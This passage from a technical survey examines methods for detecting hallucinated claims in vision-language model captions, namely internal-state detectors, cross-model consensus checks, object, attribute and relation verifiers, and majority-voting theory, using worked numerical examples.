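| Gautam and colleagues | Medical questions | No separate results for objects, attributes or relations |
| Ezzati and colleagues | Yes/no questions | Objects, attributes and relations, pooled in the main results |
| Han and colleagues | Captions and short questions | Objects best; attributes and relations less reliably; text and counts poorly |

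### Several detectors inside one model

A model's internal calculations may contain signs of an error that its repeated answers don't show. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) trains many small detectors on these calculations. Some read hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Others read the outputs of attention heads, the components that gather information from other tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so it gets 28 hidden-state detectors and 784 attention detectors. The system keeps the best detectors, selects up to ten that work well together and trains a final classifier on their outputs.

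This looks like a committee, but it is doubtful that ten detectors amount to ten witnesses. They all read one model's processing of one image. The results on CRAG-MM, a visual question-answering benchmark, also suggest that the detectors share much of their information:

| Model | Attention: best single detector | Attention: combined | Hidden states: best single detector | Hidden states: combined |
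|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.787 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.842 | 0.871 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.817 |

Combining attention detectors raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.06, but combining hidden-state detectors barely changed it. This may be because each attention head carries only part of the information, while a hidden state already includes the contributions of many heads. The combined attention detectors did about as well as one good hidden-state detector, at least for the first two models. On the second benchmark, MMMU-Pro, combining hidden-state detectors raised AUC by 0.015 to 0.025, but the scores varied by at least that much between runs.

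For a consensus check, it seems best to count the whole set as one verifier. It could still be useful, because the detectors learn from labelled errors and so might flag a false answer that the model would repeat ten times, which a vote among those ten answers cannot do. They also take little time to run. The attention version adds about 23% to the time needed to generate an answer, whereas the other methods require ten or more further queries. However, the detectors need access to the model's internal states, which rules out most closed models.

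The tests don't clearly show how well the detectors find visual errors in particular. Miyazato and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it doesn't match the reference, so the label can also cover cases where the model saw something correctly but lacked knowledge about it. They don't separate the results by type of hallucination. On CRAG-MM, 80–84% of the models' answers were hallucinated by this definition, so a detector that flagged every answer would have had a precision of at least 80%.

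Detectors of this kind may learn to recognise that the model is guessing, but they cannot recover a detail that the vision encoder has lost, such as the lettering on a distant shop sign. A second model with a different encoder might be able to read the sign.

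## Comparing the judgements of different models

A self-consistency check misses the blue coat if the model answers "blue" all ten times. Suppose a second VLM is given the same photograph and answers "red" all ten times, so at least one of the models must be wrong. Each model's semantic entropy is 0, but together the twenty answers form two equal groups with an entropy of 0.69 nats.

Disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is wrong, so a second model that misreads the image can cause a false alarm. The second model is most useful if it has a different vision encoder or was trained on different text and images, which makes it less likely to repeat the first model's errors.

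### A forerunner in text

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem using text-only language models. One model answered three times that 3691 is not prime, giving false factors each time. A second model answered correctly. The first model also answered correctly when the question was reworded to ask whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one.

Their method combines both remedies. A language model rewords the question in ten ways and discards any version with a different meaning. The original model and a second model then answer, and a language model compares each question and answer with the original pair. It has to compare whole pairs because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. A match scores 0 and a mismatch scores 1. The final score is

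Z = Z_Q + λ(Z_M + Z_QM)

where Z_Q is the average for the original model on the reworded questions, Z_M is the average for the second model on the original question, and Z_QM is the average for the second model on the reworded ones. The weight λ sets how much the second model counts.

Rewording accounted for much of the improvement. On a set of false answers about prime numbers, self-consistency caught 48.2%, rewording alone 93.2%, and the full method, with the open model Guanaco-33B as the second model, 99.4%. On false answers about US senators, the figures were 29.6%, 97.0% and 85.6%, so adding the second model lowered detection. Because every answer in these tests was false, they don't measure false alarms. Two sets of open questions also included correct answers. Compared with rewording alone, the second model, answering the reworded questions, raised AUC from 0.81 to 0.88 on one set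 and lowered it from 0.77 to 0.73 on the other.

The senator result was poor because the second model often refused to answer for lack of information. VLMs do this too, such as when a sign is too blurred to read. Counting a refusal as agreement hides errors, while counting it as disagreement flags correct claims that the second model couldn't judge. It seems safest to leave refusals out of the count and record how many there were.

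### Comparing passages or asking directly

*CrossCheckGPT* (2024) extended cross-model checking to models that take images, audio or video. It scores each sentence from a target model against a group of other models, called evidence models. The method has two forms.

In the explicit form, the evidence models never see the sentence. Each writes several descriptions of the same image, and a language model acting as judge decides whether each description supports the sentence. The score is

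C = Σⱼ ηⱼ Σₙ xⱼₙ / Σⱼ ηⱼNⱼ

where xⱼₙ is 0 if description n from model j supports the sentence and 1 if it does not, Nⱼ is the number of descriptions from that model, and ηⱼ is the model's weight. With equal weights, C is the share of descriptions that fail to support the sentence.

Suppose three evidence models write ten descriptions each. None of the descriptions mentions a blue coat, so "the woman is wearing a blue coat" scores 1. If 21 of the 30 mention the bicycle, "there is a bicycle" scores 0.3, even though no description contradicts it. The explicit form counts a missing mention as evidence against a claim, which is a serious drawback for small details that most descriptions leave out.

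The implicit form gives the evidence models the sentence directly. The prompt warns that the sentence may be inaccurate and asks for a list of possible errors. The judge reads each model's list and scores the sentence 1 if it decides there is an error and 0 if not. The sentence's final score is the weighted average of these scores. A model that would never have mentioned the bicycle in a caption now has to look for it. Besides the usual risk that the model accepts what the prompt states, asking for errors may lead it to invent some.

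The main test on images used nine VLMs, all now old. Annotators marked the facts in 30 descriptions from each model, 3,237 facts in total, and the researchers ranked the models by their share of false facts. The table compares four automatic methods with the human judgements. A rank correlation of 1 means that a method ranked the models in the same order as the human judgements did. The last column gives the ordinary correlation between scores for individual images.

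| Method | Rank correlation for models | Correlation for images |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| UniHD, an earlier detection method | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| *CrossCheckGPT*, explicit | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| *CrossCheckGPT*, implicit | 0.98 | 0.49 |

With nine models, a rank correlation of 0.98 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. This close agreement depends on the reference ranking. The implicit form's correlation was 0.65 against a ranking by CHAIR scores and 0.50 against a combined ranking by CHAIR and POPE. The explicit form did no better than SelfCheckGPT on the combined ranking, with a correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.44.

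SelfCheckGPT does badly at ranking partly because its score measures how much a model's answers vary, which changes with the temperature setting. Raising the target model's temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 increased its SelfCheckGPT score by up to 35%, while the cross-model scores changed less.

The implicit form did better than the explicit form on only one of four tasks, images. The explicit form did better on written biographies (0.77 against 0.57) and on both visual and audio descriptions of video. *CrossCheckGPT* recommends the explicit form when a model's repeated answers vary widely and the implicit form when they vary little. Four tasks are weak support for a general rule, but for claims about a photograph, the evidence favours the implicit form, in which the verifiers are asked directly.

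### A good ranking can come from poor flags

The main use of *CrossCheckGPT* is to rank models by how much they hallucinate. This is easier than flagging single claims, because errors in individual judgements can average out over hundreds of sentences.

Suppose a check flags 60% of hallucinated claims and 20% of correct ones. Model A hallucinates in 10% of its claims and model B in 30%. The check flags 24% of A's claims (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%) and 32% of B's, so it ranks the two correctly, which is enough for someone choosing between them. But only a quarter of the claims it flags for A are hallucinated, so someone using it to correct A's captions would spend most of their time on claims that were already correct.

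The correlation of 0.49 for single images is a better guide to how the implicit form would work as a filter, although it still averages over several sentences. For images, *CrossCheckGPT* reports no detection rate or false alarm rate for single claims.

### Calling a second model only when needed

Running a large second model on every claim takes a lot of compute. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) studied how much a second model helps and when it is worth the extra compute, but tested only text models on factual questions.

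They began by estimating how well any self-consistency method could do. For each question, they sampled ten answers and recorded how closely each pair agreed in meaning. They then trained a small neural network to predict hallucinations from these agreements. The best existing self-consistency scores had AUCs close to the network's, which suggests that more elaborate formulas would gain little. The network's AUC is only an estimate of the upper limit, since another network might have done better. Adding a second model's answers clearly raised this AUC, sometimes even when the second model was weaker than the first.

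Their two-stage method works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers from the original model and calculate s_self, which is 1 minus the average agreement over all pairs.
2. If s_self is below a threshold t₁, pass the answer. If it is above a higher threshold t*, flag it.
3. Otherwise, sample ten answers from the second model. Calculate s_cross, which is 1 minus the average agreement between the two models' answers, and flag the original answer if s_cross reaches a third threshold, t₂.

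In this example, s_self is uncertain between 0.3 and 0.7, and the check then flags the answer if s_cross is above 0.5. If the first model's ten answers about the coat are seven "blue", two "red" and one "purple", s_self is 0.46, which is in the uncertain range. A second model that always answers "red" agrees with two of the ten, so s_cross is 0.8 and the check flags the answer.

But if the first model outputs "blue" all ten times, s_self is 0 and the check accepts the answer without running the second model. Part of the saving therefore comes from accepting repeated errors.

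The results fit this concern. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUC averaged 0.07 to 0.10 on the three question sets. Getting 70% of that gain required calling the second model for 40% to 49% of questions, and getting 95% required calling it for 72% to 87%. A check meant to catch confident errors should probably also send some of the consistent answers to the second model, perhaps a random sample or all those on question types where the first model is known to be weak.

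The method also needs labelled questions to set its thresholds. Xue and colleagues used 400, and thresholds set on one group of questions worked nearly as well on other questions from the same dataset. In this experiment, they did not test whether thresholds set on one dataset work on another.

### Pooling the answers of a group

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, extended the idea from two models to larger teams, again with text only. They collected about 40 answers per question, split equally among the models in a team, and grouped the answers by meaning. They took the largest group as the team's answer and used the entropy of the pooled answers to measure its uncertainty, as in the example of the blue and red coats.

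They drew teams from 15 models and tested them on 11 sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. Among 586 teams of strong, well-matched models, 92% had a higher AUC than their best member did when it supplied all the answers. The average gain over the best member was a small 1.84%, enough to raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.815. The average gain over the median member was 5.63%, which may matter more in practice because people often don't know in advance which model will be best for their material.

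A team's performance depended on which models were in it. When Till and colleagues grouped models only by similar ability, some teams were uniformly weak, and 68% of all teams beat their best member. Weak models often disagreed with correct answers, which raised the entropy where it should have been low. Stronger models gained more from teaming, possibly because their errors are more consistent and so harder to detect with self-consistency.

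A majority vote can also reject a correct answer. If only one of five VLMs can read the lettering on a distant shop sign, the other four may outvote it by guessing the same common word.

These text results may not carry over to images, for two reasons. First, VLMs can all lack the same piece of evidence. Text models trained on different documents learn different facts, but if a photograph is too blurred to show what a woman is holding, every VLM has to guess, and common associations may lead them all to "umbrella". Second, when the object is clear, the evidence is available to every VLM, whereas a text model may never have learned the fact in question.

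The second reason is that a yes/no claim has only one possible wrong judgement. Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of each other. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. On yes/no claims, two wrong judgements always match, so about 6% of agreements are wrong. If there were ten equally likely wrong answers, two wrong models would match only a tenth of the time, and about 0.6% of agreements would be wrong. Xue and colleagues' tests used open factual questions, so they make agreement look more reliable than it would be for yes/no claims. This is an argument for asking an open question, such as "What colour is the coat?", when the claim allows it.

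### Weighting VLMs by their uncertainty

Yu, Jalaian and Bastian (2026), in *SCoOP*, applied pooling to VLMs. Each model answers a multiple-choice question about an image several times, and the shares of its answers form a list of probabilities pₖ over the options. The method calculates the entropy Hₖ of each list and combines the lists as

p = Σₖ wₖpₖ, with wₖ = (1/Hₖ) / Σⱼ(1/Hⱼ)

so models with more consistent answers count for more. The option with the highest pooled probability becomes the answer, and the entropy of p, divided by its maximum for that number of options, measures the uncertainty of the whole group.

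The paper's worked example has five options and two models that answer three times each. The first model chooses A once and D twice, for an entropy of 0.64 nats. The second chooses B, C and D once each, for an entropy of 1.10 nats. The models' weights are 0.63 and 0.37 respectively, which makes D the most likely answer, with a pooled probability of 0.54. The normalised entropy is 0.73, so there is not much confidence in that answer.

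In the main test, groups of three large VLMs answered 952 science questions. The pooled entropy detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.866. Relying on whichever model was least uncertain gave 0.732, and measuring the entropy of one vote per model gave 0.757. Both did worse than the three models used separately, which averaged 0.789. Voting probably did badly because three votes allow only three levels of uncertainty (all agree, two agree or none agree), while the full lists distinguish a firm preference from a narrow one.

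These questions are quite different from checking a caption, because they have fixed options and a wrong answer can come from poor knowledge of science as well as from misreading the image. To check a claim about the coat this way, someone would have to supply a list of colours or ask a yes-or-no question.

The weights also cause a problem when a model repeats an error. If a model gives the same answer every time, H is 0 and 1/H is undefined, so an implementation has to add a small constant to H. With a constant of 0.01, a model that answers "blue" ten times out of ten gets a weight of 0.97, and one that answers "red" nine times out of ten gets 0.03. The pooled entropy is 0.12 nats, compared with 0.69 for equal weights, making the group look almost certain that the coat is blue. Consistent models may well be right more often on average, as the good AUC suggests, but limiting any one model's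 weight would guard against this case.

### Looking for what captions share

Whole captions are harder to compare than multiple-choice answers because they can describe the same scene in many ways. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Long, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares captions without dividing them into claims.

Their method converts each caption into a vector that represents its meaning and stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix M. Singular value decomposition breaks M down into patterns ordered by how much of the matrix they account for. The method keeps the smallest number of patterns that account for at least 95% of the total (measured by squared singular values) and rebuilds the matrix from them. The rebuilt matrix R represents the consensus. The remainder, E = M − R, is what the consensus leaves out, and the length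 of each row of E is that caption's score. The method selects the caption with the lowest score.

Suppose three models caption a photo of a street with parked cars, and only the third caption mentions a pedestrian. Real caption vectors have about a thousand numbers, but this example uses two, one for the street and one for the pedestrian. The captions become (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.3). One pattern accounts for 98% of their total squared length, so the method keeps only that one. The remainders have lengths of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. The third caption gets the worst score whether or not the pedestrian is real, because the calculation does not use the image.

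Long and colleagues tested the method on 300 driving scenes with three small VLMs, and shrank the images to make hallucinations more likely. Individually, the models produced hallucination-free captions 71%, 71% and 80% of the time. Selecting among ten captions from one model raised this to between 73% and 81%, and selecting among captions from all three raised it to 87%. Debate, in which the models revise their captions after reading one another's, reached 79% to 82%. The pooled scores also ranked captions fairly well; their rank correlation with the share of sentences labelled false averaged 0.71.

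However, selecting a caption with no false statements rewards vagueness. In the paper's example of a street scene, the caption with the lowest score mentioned parked cars, a person near the kerb and light traffic, but no colours or vehicle types. A caption naming a white SUV, a green compact car and a blue sedan scored almost twice as high. Wording also affected the scores in ways that cannot reflect hallucination. Two captions were identical except that one said "a street scene" and the other "a street", yet they scored 0.0857 and 0.0581.

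A driving system that selects the consensus caption could discard the only one that mentions a real cyclist. One remedy is to ask the other models about any unusual detail. Here, the system would ask them whether there is a cyclist and where, then count their answers. This separates models that don't detect a cyclist from models that left the cyclist out of their captions. It can't help when every model makes the same mistake, a limitation that Long and colleagues acknowledge.

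### Calls and outputs

The methods differ in what they deliver as well as in what they cost:

| Method | Model calls | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | With ten samples of each kind, 10 to the original model and 20 to the second, plus rewording and comparison | Score for an answer |
| *CrossCheckGPT*, explicit | 10 descriptions per evidence model for each image, plus a judgement for each pair of sentence and description | Sentence scores, averaged to rank models |
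| *CrossCheckGPT*, implicit | 1 analysis and 1 judgement per evidence model for each sentence | Sentence scores, averaged to rank models |
| Xue and colleagues | 10 to the original model, and 10 to the second for uncertain cases | Flag for an answer |
| Till and colleagues | About 40, divided among the team | Chosen answer and uncertainty score |
| Yu and colleagues | Several to each VLM | Chosen answer and uncertainty score |
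| Long and colleagues | One or more captions per VLM | Ranking of captions |

For the seven claims in the example sentence and three evidence models, the implicit form takes 21 analyses of the image and 21 judgements. The explicit form takes 30 descriptions and 210 judgements, but the judge needs only text, and the same descriptions can be reused to check any later answer about that photograph. Sampling ten answers per claim from each model would take 210 calls, all involving the image. Asking each model one short question per claim takes only 21 calls, and needs no judge if the answers are "yes", "no" or "can't tell". This loses the information in repeated samples, but it produces a separate judgement from each model on each claim, which a vote requires.

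## Choosing verifiers for objects, attributes and relations

A vote requires judgements, and some verifiers can't judge some claims. An object detector can search a photograph for an umbrella, but its output doesn't show whether a woman is holding one. A VLM will answer both questions, though probably not equally well. The choice of verifiers therefore depends on the type of claim:

| Claim | Suitable verifiers | Common causes of failure |
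|---|---|---|
| An object exists | Object detector; VLM asked a short question | Small, hidden or unusual objects |
| Colour, material or state | VLM directed to the region; comparison with reference images | Odd lighting, borderline terms |
| Number | Detector's boxes; VLM asked to count | Overlapping objects, duplicate boxes |
| Position | Comparison of box positions; VLM | Depth, unclear point of view |
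| Action or interaction | VLM | Tendency to answer "yes" |

### Objects

An open-vocabulary detector accepts any word or phrase as a query. If the query is "umbrella" and the image doesn't contain one, the detector may still put a box around a bag or a lamp. Its scores rank the boxes but aren't probabilities that the object exists, and they change with the wording of the query.

*Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, from September 2026, turns this variation into evidence. The method (SSAV) assumes that rewording a query shouldn't change where a real object is found. For the umbrella, it sends four separate queries to a detector called OWL-ViT: "umbrella", "a photo of umbrella", "an image containing umbrella" and "umbrella in the scene". It then calculates a score as follows:

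1. Average the highest score from each query to get S_sem.
2. Take the best box from each query and link any two that overlap enough. The area they share must be at least half of the total area they cover.
3. Find the largest group of linked boxes. Its share of the four queries is ρ, and the average overlap between its boxes is u (set to 1/4 if the group has only one box).
4. For each query in the group, compare the best box with the second best. With o = s/(1 − s) for a box with score s, calculate o₁/(o₁ + o₂), which is 0.5 for a tie and approaches 1 for a clear winner. The average is d.
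5. Combine the results as S = √(S_sem × ρ × u × d).

These invented values show how the score behaves:

| Scene | S_sem | ρ | u | d | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bicycle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| No umbrella | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Two similar bicycles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

The third row shows a weakness that the paper acknowledges. Two queries find one bicycle and two find the other, so the score drops even though the claim "there is a bicycle" is true. With a threshold of 0.4, the check would flag the claim.

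The four queries also share one detector. If the woman were carrying a rolled-up newspaper that looked like an umbrella, all four might lead the detector to mistake it for one. Their agreement shows that the detector's response is stable, so a consensus check should count SSAV as one verifier.

The tests used three older VLMs. When LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 photographs, 49.4% of its captions mentioned at least one absent object. Removing the objects that SSAV rejected lowered this to 32.8%. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 43.4%, so a little over a third of the improvement came from making fewer claims. SSAV rejected 464 claims, but the captions contained only 373 clear hallucinations and 38 claims with ambiguous labels, so at least 53 of the rejected objects were in the pictures.

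For yes/no questions, SSAV adjusts the VLM's preference for "yes" or "no" instead of replacing it. On POPE, SSAV raised LLaVA's accuracy from 79.9% to 83.1% when the questions about absent objects named things that often appear with the visible ones. It lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 88.5% when the absent objects were chosen at random. The detector helps most where the VLM is likely to infer objects from context, and elsewhere it can change correct answers to wrong ones.

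Consulting a detector even once produced much of the gain. On one of the harder sets of POPE questions, LLaVA alone was right 77.7% of the time. A single detector query raised this to 80.2%, averaging four queries to 80.5%, and the full method to 82.0%. Rewording by itself added little, and checking the location added more. The extra time was modest, at about 16% of what LLaVA needed to write the captions.

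*R-CoV* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) checks locations without a separate detector. It prompts the VLM for an object's bounding box, draws the box on the image and has the VLM describe that region seven times. A language model then checks whether each description mentions the object. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 had invented a handbag. When asked to locate it, the model gave a box around a hand, and its descriptions of that region did not mention a handbag.

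The method flags an object if fewer than 10% of the descriptions mention it, so with seven descriptions, a single mention is enough to pass the object. Raising the threshold to 20%, which requires two mentions, lowered LLaVA's accuracy on 900 POPE questions from 91.6% to 88.8%. At 30%, the accuracy was 87.0%, the same as without the check. A description can easily leave out a real object, so a majority vote would cause too many false alarms here.

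Small objects are also difficult to verify. Cropping the image around a small object should help by giving the VLM more visual tokens for it, but it also removes the surroundings. When Xie and colleagues showed LLaVA only the crop, accuracy fell to 83.9%, lower than with no check at all. The whole image with a thin red box worked best. Supplying both the whole image and a crop might preserve context and detail, but their comparison didn't include that option.

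When an object is partly hidden, a detector's failure to find it is weak evidence that it is absent. *CutPaste&Find* (2025) describes a check that treats an undetected object as suspicious and then asks a visual question-answering model whether it is there. This seems better than letting the detector decide alone.

The same applies to unusual objects. SSAV's caption test covered only CHAIR's 80 common object types, so it doesn't show how well the method would handle a spokeshave (a woodworking tool). A detector that doesn't recognise the word may return low scores for all four queries, and several VLMs may reject the claim for the same reason. A query for "hand tool" could at least show whether the image contains a candidate worth examining.

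### Attributes

An attribute check has to find the right object first. *CutPaste&Find* locates the object with the Grounding DINO detector, then judges the attribute in two ways. It asks BLIP-2, an older model that answers questions about images, a question such as "Is the coat blue?" and uses the probability of "yes" as a score. It also crops the coat from the photograph and compares its image vector with those of stored pictures that people have labelled "blue coat". Similar vectors count as evidence for the claim.

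Raw similarity scores are hard to interpret because two pictures of the same kind of thing can look different. A genuine wooden medicine cabinet scored only 0.558 in one comparison. The method therefore divides the score by the highest similarity between any two stored pictures. If the coat scores 0.60 and the two most similar blue coats in the collection score 0.80 against each other, the adjusted score is 0.75.

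This correction may not separate colour from shape. A red coat may resemble a blue coat because both have sleeves, buttons and a collar. Comparing the crop with stored red coats as well would make the test more specific. If the adjusted scores were 0.75 for blue and 0.90 for red, the comparison would count against "blue", although 0.75 looks high on its own.

The published results don't show how accurate either attribute check is. The two benchmarks cover objects and relations, and the only evidence on attributes is individual examples. The method gave "leather" a score of 0.92 for a couch and "smiling" a score of 0.34 for a baby that another system had wrongly described as smiling. The couch question was about a black leather couch, but the output scored only "leather", so a verifier can also leave part of a claim unchecked.

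The object results show that small tests can overstate accuracy. In one set of POPE questions, half ask about objects that are present and half about absent objects that often accompany the visible ones. The method answered 94.7% of these questions correctly on small samples, but only 81.3% on the full set.

Odd lighting can mislead several verifiers into agreeing, because they all receive the same pixels. Under an orange street lamp, for example, a white coat may look orange in the photograph. A tight crop makes this worse by removing the pavement and other surroundings that show the colour of the light. The people who label the test data also have to decide whether "the coat is orange" describes how the coat looks or its actual colour. Otherwise, a unanimous vote could count as correct under one reading and wrong under the other.

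Verifiers may also detect the same colour but name it differently. Three verifiers that would call a coat "maroon", "red" and "burgundy" might split two to one on "Is the coat red?", even though the image is clear. An open question shows whether the answers are similar, like these, or incompatible, like "red" and "blue". The same problem affects "young", "large" and "almost empty", for which a split vote may be the most accurate result.

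A detector can count objects by counting its boxes, but the result depends on the minimum score for keeping a box. If the boxes around three people score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.35, a minimum of 0.5 gives a count of two and a minimum of 0.3 gives three. Lowering the minimum may also admit a second box around someone already counted. A VLM is a useful second verifier because it may miss different people than the detector does. It should answer "How many people are there?" without seeing the disputed number, because the waterlily experiments showed that a number in the prompt can shift the model's count towards that number.

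### Relations

Positions in the image are the easiest relations to check with a detector. Suppose that in a photograph 1,000 pixels wide, the centre of the woman's box is 300 pixels from the left edge and the centre of the bicycle's box is 700. A short program can compare the two numbers and flag "The woman is to the right of the bicycle". It should withhold judgement when the centres are close together.

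Comparing box positions works only for the viewer's left and right. "To the driver's left" requires knowing which way the driver faces, and "behind" requires depth. Overlapping boxes are also ambiguous, since a woman holding an umbrella can produce much the same boxes as a woman standing in front of an umbrella stand. Checking actions and interactions requires a verifier that interprets the scene, usually a VLM.

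VLMs make many relation errors themselves. *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tri-HE, a benchmark of 300 images and 1,226 questions. Each answer was split into triplets such as "people – walking around – area", and GPT-4 judged whether a written record of the image supported each one. Each unsupported triplet counted as either an object error or a relation error.

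Relation errors were more common than object errors in five of the seven models in the main test, by 2 to 5 percentage points. The other two, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA-3.2, made more object errors. For LLaVA-1.5, 18.6% of triplets had an object error and 22.0% had a relation error. A relation error required both objects to be right, so the model got the relation wrong in about 27% of the triplets with correct objects (22.0/81.4).

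All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to models available in late 2026. Many of the questions also required common-sense inference, such as whether a place was busy, which differs from checking a relation like "to the right of". Correlations between the automatic judgements and human ratings ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model. All six models examined further made fewer relation errors on pairs of objects that they mentioned often, and this may be the finding that carries over most readily. Testing a relation verifier on familiar pairs, such as a person and a chair, may therefore overstate its accuracy.

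Actions should be tested separately. *Verb Mirage* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested models on photographs of people using objects, with questions about actions that were plausible but absent. For a person holding a cup, the question might be "Is someone washing a cup?" The models, again mostly from 2023 and 2024, tended to answer "yes" whether or not the action was taking place.

They also combined the answers of three models. The published accuracy, precision and recall make it possible to calculate how each would have performed as a verifier on questions that named the object:

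| Verifier | False action claims flagged | True action claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 74% | 13% |
| InstructBLIP | 65% | 13% |
| All three combined | 68% | 9% |

Combining the models reduced false alarms but caught fewer false claims than MiniCPM or Qwen-VL-Chat alone. If the three models had made independent errors, a majority vote would have caught about 82% of false claims. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the models' similar biases. Agreement that an action is taking place is therefore weak evidence when every verifier is biased towards answering "yes".

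Using probabilities instead of literal answers may partly solve this problem. LLaVA-1.5 was right on only 52% of these yes/no questions, yet its probabilities of "yes" ranked the actions better than a model trained specifically on that dataset did. It apparently had useful information about which actions were more likely, but its cut-off for "yes" was too low. Labelled examples can help set a better cut-off. Cropping to the person and object barely changed LLaVA's accuracy on actions, though it might help more with a colour.

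*CutPaste&Find* reports a similar weakness. Its published figures imply that, on a benchmark of relations, it flagged 70% of false claims and 12% of true ones about the whole image, but only 55% and 11% for relations between particular marked objects. It also recognised that two women were playing table tennis but couldn't establish whether they were playing against each other, a claim that may need its own question.

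### Newer models on real caption errors

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) tested newer VLMs on about 104,000 labelled sentences, most of them from captions written by other models. Each VLM scored how well a single sentence fitted an image, from 0 to 100. Annotators could mark a sentence "unknown" if, for instance, the object was too small to recognise. The researchers excluded these sentences, but a consensus check used on new photographs will still have to handle such cases.

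This table gives AUC for five of the models, averaged over captions from eight VLMs and for two of those VLMs separately:

| Verifier | Average | ShareGPT captions | Gemini 3 Pro captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4, 400B | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3, 235B | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 72B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was the best verifier on average but did little better than chance when checking its own captions. Those captions were hard for every verifier (the best AUC was 0.62), so bias towards its own output can't fully explain the result. Better captioning models seem to make subtler mistakes, so a verifier that catches an older model's obvious errors may be of little use on a newer one.

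The weakest categories in HalDec-Bench were direction and number. Direction means which way something faces, so the result doesn't directly apply to "right of". Wrong positions count as location errors, and wrong connections between objects count as relation errors. A detector's boxes wouldn't help check a claim such as "the woman is facing the bicycle" either, and agreement among VLMs would need testing on labelled examples of such claims.

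Averaging the scores of two verifiers usually helped. Llama 4 (the 109B version) and GPT-5-mini together had an AUC of 0.74 on GPT-4o's captions, compared with 0.70 for the better of the two alone. A second verifier can't add much when neither can detect the error, and the pair reached only 0.58 on Gemini 3 Pro's captions.

### The umbrella, the coat and the bicycle

The three errors in the example sentence need different groups of verifiers. Suppose a check has a detector using SSAV, a program that compares box positions, and two VLMs. They might return these results:

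| Verifier | There is an umbrella | The coat is blue | The woman is to the right of the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Flag (score 0.21) | No judgement | No judgement |
| Box positions | No judgement | No judgement | Flag |
| VLM A | Flag | Flag (answers "red") | Flag |
| VLM B | Flag | Flag (answers "dark red") | Pass |

The detector can check whether the umbrella is present. It can also find the coat, but a search for "blue coat" may return the red one because it is also a coat, so a high score shouldn't count as a vote for "blue". For the third claim, the detector finds both the woman and the bicycle, which supports the claims that each is present but doesn't establish their relative position.

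A program could easily record this last result as a pass because the detector reported nothing wrong. Suppose the check uses only the detector and the two VLMs, and flags a claim when at least two of the three flag it. The detector's missing verdict then counts as a vote for "right of". If VLM A flags the claim and VLM B passes it, the false claim passes by two votes to one, although the only two verifiers that judged it disagreed.

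The detection and false alarm rates can depend heavily on how a detector is counted when it provides no information about a relation. Suppose each of the two VLMs flags 70% of false relation claims and 15% of true ones, and their errors are independent. If the detector is counted as passing the claim, both VLMs must flag it, so the detection rate is 49% and the false alarm rate is 2%. If the detector is counted as flagging the claim, one VLM is enough, and the rates are 91% and 28%.

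The check should therefore treat "no judgement" like a refusal and leave it out of the count. For "right of", it can also compare box positions, which gives three actual votes, two of them to flag. For "holding" or "riding", box positions don't show whether the relation holds, so a third vote would have to come from another VLM.

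## Combining the votes

Two verifiers voted to flag the bicycle claim and one voted to pass it. A majority rule flags the claim, a rule that requires a unanimous vote to flag passes it, and a rule that gives some verifiers more weight than others could do either.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. His theorem applies to a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is more than half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority of an odd-sized group is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

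If each voter is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2% and a majority of eleven 98.8%. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. With voters who are right 40% of the time, majorities of three, five and eleven are right 35.2%, 31.7% and 24.7% of the time.

Verifiers can meet the first condition and still miss most hallucinations in a majority vote. Suppose hallucinations make up 10% of claims, and each verifier flags 30% of them and 2% of correct claims. Each verifier is right about 91% of the time, but a majority of five flags only 16% of the hallucinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a conditional version of the theorem that excludes this case. It requires voters' errors to be independent once the correct option is fixed,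 and voters to be better than chance whichever option is correct. In a consensus check, the second requirement means that each verifier must flag more than 50% of hallucinations and less than 50% of correct claims.

These five cautious verifiers could still be useful if one flag were enough to count a claim as a hallucination. Under that rule, they catch 83% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag 9.6% of the correct claims.

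### Counting the flags

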